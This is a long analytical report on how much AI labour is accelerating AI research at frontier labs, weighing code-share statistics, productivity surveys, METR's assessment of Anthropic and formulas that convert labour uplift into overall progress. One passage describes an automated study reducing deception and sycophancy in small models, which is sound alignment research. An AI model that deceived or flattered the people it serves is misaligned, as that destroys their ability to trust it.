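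Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of labour.

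Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is about as good now, though some disagree. The company also tracks how often Claude completes a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, so the measure depends on the same kind of model it assesses.

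Google says AI generates 75% of new code across the company, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers have to approve the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Most of Google's programmers work on products such as search, advertising and maps, so the figure is weak evidence about AI research.

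By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer thought the percentage of code written by AI was worth measuring. The company now tracks productivity and quality instead, according to *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026). This makes sense, because a percentage already near its maximum can't rise much more even if the tools become far more useful.

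The figure for Google DeepMind comes closer to measuring AI's part in research. 虎嗅网 reports that AI made 91.3% of the lab's code changes as of September 2026, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the shared code) were "fully autonomous", meaning a person had sent the AI fewer than three messages. It concludes that the other 88.1% still needed people to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite core parts.

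The number of messages a researcher sends doesn't reliably show how much the AI did alone. If a researcher wrote one long message with the whole design, the change would count as autonomous even though the researcher had done most of the thinking. It would not count if the researcher had only typed "continue" three times, which contributes almost nothing. Still, the gap between 91.3% and 11.9% is so wide that it would be a mistake to read 91.3% as the share of programming that DeepMind's AI does alone.

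Another problem with using the DeepMind figure as evidence of a feedback loop is that it may include code written by another company's models. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* cites a Business Insider report that some DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, although Google's engineers generally use the company's own Gemini models. A lab could in principle have AI write all its code without its own models writing any of it.

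OpenAI's figure is the least informative because 虎嗅网 gives only a range shared by Anthropic and OpenAI and doesn't explain what either company counted. Meta's figure is a target. According to *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated*, Meta expects 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit in 2026. Semafor describes this as similar to Google's level, but Meta's target mainly measures how many engineers use AI. If all engineers wrote equal amounts, Meta could reach it with AI producing about 49% of the code (0.65 × 0.75).

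Surveys of programmers give lower numbers, partly because they measure something different. EconoTimes describes one by Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code. The 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. They worked at many companies, and their estimates included code they had written with AI's help.

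Companies also publish examples of projects that AI made faster. Google completed one complicated code migration six times as fast as it could have a year earlier. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that a Chrome browser team was on track to finish two years of work in three months. This forecast was for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. AI can do this unusually well because existing tests show whether the program still behaves as before. Semafor doubts that anyone outside Google could check such timings.

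### How well does AI carry out research steps?

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tests whether Claude can improve an experiment, run a whole project and choose what to do next.

In the simplest test, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the result. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

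Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real gain in training speed, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all start from the same program. It shows very fast improvement at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

Anthropic gave Claude more freedom in a project it published in April 2026. The question was whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak model performs, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model performs after training on correct answers. Researchers then train the strong model with the weak model's supervision and measure how much of the gap it closes:

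share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60%, the ceiling 80% and the result 75%, the method would have recovered three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings with one another, recovered 97%.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80. Cost is a fairer comparison than hours and makes the agents look better, since they used only about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Anthropic also cautions that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

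In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a broader study from Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The failures were "well-characterized", meaning researchers could already measure them, which gave the agents a score to aim for.

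Both studies show that AI can do a good deal of research without help once someone has defined success, but they don't show how much of Anthropic's progress came from this kind of work. The first result did not carry over to large models, and the second was about small models. Both were also safety research, so even a complete success might not have made Anthropic's next model more capable.

Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's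 choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20%.

The result for ordinary research would depend on how often people go wrong. If one decision in ten were a detour and the other nine were strong choices, a model with these success rates would win about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Letting such a model make every decision would be a bad idea, but a researcher could still benefit from seeing its suggestions if they could recognise the good ones.

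### What has AI saved in training?

A saving in training a real frontier model is better evidence of a feedback loop than any of these tests. The best-documented case is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better programs. Gemini models propose changes to code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

When Google DeepMind launched AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported that the agent had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in training a neural network. By the company's own measurement, this made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is an example of a lab's AI improving the lab's own AI.

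The two percentages also show why a large improvement to one part can have a small effect on the whole. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 81% as long (1 ÷ 1.23), which saves 19%. If that reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total (0.01 ÷ 0.19), so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into a similar limit, since Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

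A 1% saving on the roughly $0.5 billion that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 would have been worth $5 million. But it is tiny compared with yearly software progress. Anson Ho's best guess is that better methods make a lab's compute ten times as effective each year, which would take about 230 independent savings of 1%.

Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up came from a test on a small program with plenty of room for improvement, while AlphaEvolve started from a kernel that Google's engineers had already tuned. Most of the code behind a frontier model is probably more like the kernel, at least in the parts that use the most compute.

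Google also credited AlphaEvolve with improvements to data centres and chip design, according to Sacra's *Automating research feedback loops*. Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, added examples from outside the company, including genomics and power grids. These uses may be valuable, but they don't improve the next Gemini model.

Google made a much larger claim in November 2026, when DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major reason for the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI now helps researchers design networks, choose settings, generate training data and find bugs.

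Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control some of the compute for developing the next Gemini models. That would be a large step beyond writing code, because compute limits how many ideas a lab can test. But neither account gives the amount of compute or an estimate of how much worse Gemini 4 would have been without AI's help. Four releases in five weeks are also weak evidence, since a lab can quickly release several versions of one model.

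If AI were already finding large improvements to algorithms, public results might show some acceleration. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concluded in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* that the public record of algorithmic optimisation did not yet show an appreciable acceleration. METR found this puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried in January, using a simple model and very little compute, and labs had announced many efficiency gains found by their own AI tools.

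Labs may keep their best results private, so a study of public records would miss them. Or most of the gains they announce may be about as small as AlphaEvolve's 1%. The public record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that current models can speed up every kind of algorithmic research.

### Do the self-reports hold up?

Critics of Anthropic's June report doubted its motives and its conclusions. Scientific American noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that the report came out only days after the company confidentially filed to list its shares. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train". Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's questions about whether it had exaggerated what its systems can do.

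Anthropic is about to sell shares, which gives it a reason to choose flattering numbers, but the numbers may still be accurate. It also published several facts that weaken its case, including the 20% result on strong human choices. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made a more serious criticism, telling the magazine that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful but not that it has made "a great leap".

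Anthropic responds to this kind of objection by arguing that AI rarely advances through great leaps. In its view, researchers mostly make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. The history of algorithms only partly supports this view, since the Transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the long-run gain in efficiency. But labs' recent progress probably depends more on smaller improvements, the kind that Claude can help with.

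Experts disagree about how to interpret labs' use of AI even when they accept the facts. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Some observers see the spread of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. People inside the companies disagree too. According to 环球网, 404 Media reported in June 2026 that a number of Google's engineers doubted the usefulness of its AI coding tools while managers heavily promoted them.

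Controlled trials avoid some of these disputes because they don't rely on anyone's opinion of the tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before the trial, the programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, but the programmers' estimates were far from the measured result.

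The trial can't show that AI slows down a lab in 2026, because its programmers used tools that predate agents able to work for hours. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI to add. The trial's more lasting result is that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Anthropic cites METR's work for this reason and expects its researchers' true gain to be somewhat lower than the fourfold increase they reported with Claude Mythos Preview.

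METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. In *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026), Becker and colleagues report that 30–50% of participants held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI was probably especially useful for these tasks, so leaving them out makes it look less helpful than it is.

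AI now reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR thinks AI probably now speeds programmers up but regards these data as weak evidence of how much. It also had difficulty measuring the time of people who ran several agents at once. They may take longer over each task and still finish more tasks in a day.

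Neither trial took place inside a frontier lab. A lab could run a better one because it has the newest models, thousands of suitable tasks and staff it already pays. But a fair comparison would require some staff to work without AI for a while, which few labs would want while competing with each other.

### What could labs measure instead?

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. Five rely on experiments, such as tests that compare AI alone, people alone and the two together. Two rely on surveys, three on records of daily work, and four on facts about the organisation. The researchers recommend using several at once because each can mislead.

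Five of the metrics bear most directly on how much research AI does:

| Metric | What a lab would record | Does it show outside inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Estimated speed-up or hours saved on each kind of task | No |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | Only time spent reading papers |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | No |
| Compute distribution | FLOP used for each purpose | No |
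| Capital share | Compute costs divided by total R&D spending | Only as part of the total |

Staff surveys are cheap, and Anthropic already runs them. Chan and colleagues propose asking about each type of task separately, from fixing code to analysing data. Surveys are prone to the errors that METR found, and they can also miss a task that AI has taken over completely, because researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job.

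Records of researchers' time would come from software that monitors their screens and sorts their activity into categories. If researchers spent less time writing code and more time instructing an AI and checking its output, that would be strong evidence of automation. The records would not show whether researchers did better work, and they would omit ideas people had away from their computers. Staff may also object to the surveillance.

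Headcount is an ambiguous sign of how much research a lab has automated. Automation may reduce the number of researchers a lab needs, but Chan and colleagues warn that headcount could rise first. As long as AI can't do everything, it makes the people who do the rest more valuable, so a lab may hire more of them. Headcount also changes when a company raises money or alters its plans.

How a lab divides its compute could be more revealing. A lab that hands work over to AI will need more chips to run its coding and research agents. Comparing this with the compute it uses to serve customers would help separate automation from ordinary growth. But if employees use a rival's agent, the computing happens on the rival's servers and may not appear in the lab's records. Google's internal figures could therefore leave out some of the work Claude does for DeepMind.

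The capital share is the easiest of the five to calculate from existing accounts. If a lab spends $8 billion on compute, $1.5 billion on staff and $0.5 billion on data and other costs, its capital share is 80% (8 ÷ 10). If it then doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89% (16 ÷ 18), although AI may not have taken over any tasks.

This metric also makes labs look more self-sufficient than they are. Most labs pay other companies for their compute, so a higher capital share usually means that more of the research budget goes to other companies. The example includes purchased data in the total but doesn't list it separately. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version, which the economist Philip Trammell calls the network-adjusted capital share. It would measure whether AI research could continue without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This version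 would cover workers at TSMC and Mercor, but it still wouldn't show which organisation made each input.

A lab could report all 14 metrics without showing how much of its progress came from its own outputs, because none of them records whether the ideas, code or data it used came from inside or outside the lab. Even the one that tracks yearly savings in compute would not distinguish the lab's own methods from those it read about. The proposal aims instead to show how automation affects progress and human oversight.

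The researchers also doubt that outsiders could trust the numbers without checking them, because labs would collect most of them and a lab that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated. The researchers suggest that independent organisations run some of the surveys and that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Even accurate figures could mislead if people remained essential to a single step. A lab might automate nearly everything else without getting much faster, then speed up sharply when it automated that last step.

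### Do any rules require this reporting?

The leading labs have safety frameworks, documents in which they promise to take precautions when a model reaches certain levels of ability. Three of them cover AI research, according to Chan and colleagues:

- Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one.
- OpenAI's "High" level is a model as useful as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.
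- Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could greatly accelerate AI development.

To judge whether a model has crossed one of these lines, a lab has to estimate how much AI contributes to research, but it doesn't have to publish that contribution as a percentage, and each lab uses its own definition. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) assesses one model against DeepMind's framework. Such reports help judge whether a model is dangerous, but they follow the release of particular models and aren't designed to track a lab's research over time.

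Legal disclosure requirements also address AI's part in research only indirectly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A developer can do this without revealing how much code or research its models produce. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which many labs stopped publishing in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how much compute a lab's research agents use.

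## How much faster does AI labour make progress?

Estimates that cover the whole research process imply that AI made overall progress at Anthropic, the lab we have the most evidence about, about 1.2 times as fast in spring 2026 and perhaps 1.7 times as fast by November. If so, the company would have made about 15% less progress without AI in the spring, and would make about 40% less now. These speedups are much smaller than the fivefold one that might be expected if AI writes 80% of a lab's code and people write only a fifth.

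### Four kinds of uplift

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else. If AI writes 80% of the code, writing the rest takes four hours. The week's work then takes 24 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.67 times. If the researcher also spends six hours instructing the AI and checking its code, the work takes 30 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.33 times.

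Checking AI agents' work can take a lot of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

This example measures only one of the things people mean by "uplift". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates four:

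| Measure | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would staff without AI have to do everything to be as productive as they are now? |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many similar staff would the company need without AI? |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Fraction of work done by AI | How much of the work did AI do? |

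Having four times as many researchers (parallel acceleration) helps a company much less than having the same researchers think, talk and type four times as fast (serial acceleration). With more researchers, the company has to coordinate them, and some steps still have to wait for others. Speeding up the same researchers avoids both problems.

The speed-up on current work can greatly overstate how much faster AI makes progress, because that work includes many things nobody would have done by hand, such as Claude's 800 fixes to Anthropic's API.

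The fraction of work done by AI is the hardest measure to convert into a speed-up, partly because it is unclear how to count the time people spend learning enough to direct the AI. Examples of this measure include the share of code written by AI and one of the metrics in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of AI R&D is done by AI.

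### From eight times the code to 2.5 times the research

The amount of code researchers produce is more informative than the share AI writes, because it also reflects how they use the time they save. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report of an eightfold increase in code per person to estimate serial labour acceleration. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, the result is

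uplift = (growth in code)^(coding's share of time) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Progress speeds up less than code output grows because each extra line contributes less when researchers aren't also doing more thinking and planning.

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would have moved much of their time away from coding, so they would have had to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the estimate is 2.75. If it is a good replacement, they would have spent nearly all their time on coding and needed to be only about four times as fast, and the estimate is 3.07.

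A bigger problem is that eight times as many lines may not be eight times as much useful code. In METR's early trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of about two. Researchers also make things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page that displays the tasks in a project, and some may write more code just because it has become fun.

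Kwa's central estimate after these adjustments is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic's technical staff gave a higher estimate in a survey, saying that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic reported this in April 2026 in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), but concluded that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall progress. It estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold.

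Redwood Research doubted both numbers. It guessed that serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, though it had low confidence in both estimates. It also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, not even the question it asked, so readers couldn't tell which kind of uplift the staff meant.

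Earlier surveys had similar problems. *wunan's shortform*, a forum post, cites another Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. The gap suggests that a few very high answers pulled up the mean. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty judging their own speed. METR's own survey that month asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since someone can work much faster on things that matter little.

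Redwood also thought 40-fold was far too high a requirement for doubling progress. It estimated that a serial acceleration of about fivefold would be enough, while the AI Futures Project's model implied about eightfold. Anthropic may have meant only that its survey results would have to reach 40-fold before progress doubled, which would be reasonable if respondents mostly answered from general impressions.

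Anthropic also argued that any AI-driven acceleration behind Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so it wasn't evidence about Mythos itself. Redwood called this backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

### Converting labour into progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need chips. Redwood's formula for research speed, R, is

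R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is serial labour acceleration and C is the growth in compute for experiments. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If labour speeds up fourfold and compute stays the same, research speeds up by 4^0.55, or 2.14.

Redwood assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from this research and one-third from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress, S, is therefore

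S = ⅔ × R + ⅓

A fourfold acceleration would make research 2.14 times as fast and overall progress ⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓ = 1.76 times as fast. (Redwood rounds these to 2.15 and 1.75.) Redwood's own guess is an acceleration of 1.55 times, which would make research 1.27 times as fast and overall progress 1.18 times as fast.

The two-thirds figure roughly matches other evidence. If software becomes ten times as efficient each year, as Anson Ho guesses, and training compute grows fivefold, software accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute. Using 59% would lower the result for a fourfold acceleration from 1.76 to 1.67.

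A speed-up can also be converted into a counterfactual share. A lab that moves S times as fast with AI would make only 1/S as much progress without it, so it would lose

1 − 1/S

of its current progress. That is 43% for a fourfold labour acceleration and 15% for Redwood's 1.55.

The exponents matter a lot. Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, with compute's exponent making up the rest. The table shows the speed-up in progress, with the share lost without AI in brackets:

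| Serial labour acceleration | Labour exponent 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.09 (9%) | 1.18 (15%) | 1.24 (19%) |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.21 (17%) | 1.44 (30%) | 1.60 (37%) |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 1.34 (26%) | 1.76 (43%) | 2.09 (52%) |

To double overall progress, labour would have to accelerate 3.7-fold with the highest exponent, 5.3-fold with the middle one and 21-fold with the lowest. Anthropic's figure of 40 would require an exponent of about 0.25, slightly below Redwood's range. That is possible, especially since Redwood doesn't trust the formula for increases of more than about 30-fold. But an exponent that low would mean research depends mostly on compute and even very fast researchers add little.

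Kwa's figure of about 3.5 for a doubling is consistent with Redwood's 5.3. Both use the same exponents, but Kwa calculates when research speed, R, would double, which happens before overall progress doubles.

These percentages describe what would happen if a lab lost its AI, before it could hire more people. They slightly overstate the loss, because the lab could run experiments on the chips its agents had been using. If the agents took up 10% of research compute, freeing those chips would make research about 5% faster. The percentages also include help from other companies' models, so they measure a lab's reliance on its own outputs only if its staff mainly use its own AI.

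### What METR found at Anthropic

The conversion starts with a guess about labour and estimates progress from it. In late 2026, METR instead measured Anthropic's progress first and then judged how much of it was due to AI. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

The best summary of progress METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

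A speed-up of 1.9 times means Anthropic has added 0.9 times its old pace. If AI supplied 80% of that gain, or 0.72, Anthropic would progress at 1.18 times its old pace without AI and lose 38% of its current progress. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. If AI still supplied 80% of the gain, the loss would be 18% at the low end and 53% at the high end.

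Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The 1.9 is easier to examine, but it is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. The figure may be lower because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. With a speed-up of 1.4 and the same 80%, Anthropic would lose 23% of its progress without AI.

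*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put AI's acceleration of research progress at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's threshold of a doubling in progress due to AI.

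### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used METR's findings to estimate how much AI alone had sped up Anthropic. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the speed at 1.7 times the historical pace. The simplest way to get this figure is to add METR's 0.72 to the old speed of 1. The formula 1 − 1/S then gives a loss of 41%, slightly more than the 38% above because it leaves out the part of the acceleration that AI didn't cause.

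Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed Redwood's formula, had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

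Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median simulation, an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers arrived in February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because AI improved faster than those two figures imply in most of the simulations that matched November alone. They also made several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

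This method assumes that METR's estimate is right and the old model was wrong. The result had less than a 4% chance under the old model, so the measurement could also be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but reached no strong conclusions.

With Redwood's formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up would require a serial labour acceleration of 3.7. That is more than twice Redwood's guess for the spring, though Anthropic's models had improved a good deal by November.

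Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a much higher labour acceleration, of about ten times. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. She reasons that if AI has doubled overall progress, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before, because training compute is growing at its usual rate. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so she squares that figure to get a labour acceleration of four to nine times. She then raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

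Cotra notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about twelvefold. Under Redwood's formula, a twelvefold uplift would make progress 2.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. With the lowest labour exponent, the formula gives 1.74, which matches METR's estimate. So the staff may be overestimating their uplift, or they may be right and extra labour may matter less than Redwood assumes. Cotra's explanation that ideas have become harder to find would also narrow the gap between the 2.9 figure and METR's estimate.

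### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR's measurement could be right even if its explanation is wrong. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup at the time because the agents weren't good enough. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

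This objection is serious because the two accelerations look very similar and neither lab has clearly sped up twice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures, but found no acceleration on the fourth.

METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure is about why progress was still faster in October 2026. So reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI labour could have kept it going, but the evidence that persuaded METR of this isn't public.

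Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) also attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. But he accepts that AI labour has had a large effect, and argues that this already rules out the strongest claims about compute as a bottleneck, because AI labour couldn't have sped up progress this much if faster researchers could do almost nothing without more chips. He thinks a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

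*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and shows that the scores also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, Anthropic would lose 31% of its current progress without AI. A jump alone doesn't fit the data well, because unreleased models continued to improve faster than the old trend.

A second acceleration at OpenAI would help decide between these explanations. The company's progress already sped up in 2024 with reasoning models, and its staff also use coding agents heavily. If AI labour is now the main driver, OpenAI's progress should speed up again, unless its agents are less useful or its research depends more on compute.

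### Could Anthropic's 14-day wait serve as a test?

In November 2026, Anthropic decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as an experiment. It could measure how much each new model speeds up work on the next one, but not how much progress would be lost without AI, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

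The effect on overall progress would probably be too small to see. Suppose the AI speed-up rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November through two new models, each of which made progress 1.19 times as fast. Waiting two weeks for one of them would cost

14 × (1 − 1/1.19) = 2.2 days of progress

On METR's graph, Anthropic's score rises by about 29 points a year, so it rises by less than 0.2 points in 2.2 days. Two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same model differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points.

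Anthropic would have a better chance of seeing an effect in daily records, such as how many experiments each team completes and how often it finds an improvement that holds up in a larger test. Even these could mislead, because researchers might save the tasks that suit the new model until they can use it, which would make the two weeks look unusually slow and the following days unusually fast. Many experiments also take longer than 14 days, so part of the benefit would appear long after the wait ended.

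Other changes at Anthropic will make a simple before-and-after comparison harder. The company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) notes that it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

If the safety teams get each new model on the first day, Anthropic could compare them with the capabilities teams, which wait two weeks. It could check whether the safety teams' output rises during those two weeks while the capabilities teams' output stays flat, and whether the capabilities teams then catch up. But the two groups do different work, so a new model may help one more than the other. A cleaner test would be to give the model to a randomly chosen half of the capabilities teams after 14 days and to the other half after 28.

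## What does outside dependence do to an in-house feedback loop?

AI may already have sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. A single lab could speed up much further if its AI can also do the work that outsiders now do, even if most of the lab's progress comes from outside today. Otherwise, even a very large speed-up inside the lab would achieve little. Outside papers and code look fairly easy to replace, and data is easy to replace in some subjects. No lab could soon replace its chip suppliers, and researchers disagree about how far software can improve without more chips.

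### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a lab's own work supplies a share s of its progress, and automation makes that work m times as fast while everyone else carries on as before. If inside and outside work are substitutes, their contributions add up, and the lab's progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s) + s × m

If they are complements, each improvement needs both, one after the other. The lab does its own part in 1/m of the time but still has to wait for the rest, so the factor is

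1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ m)

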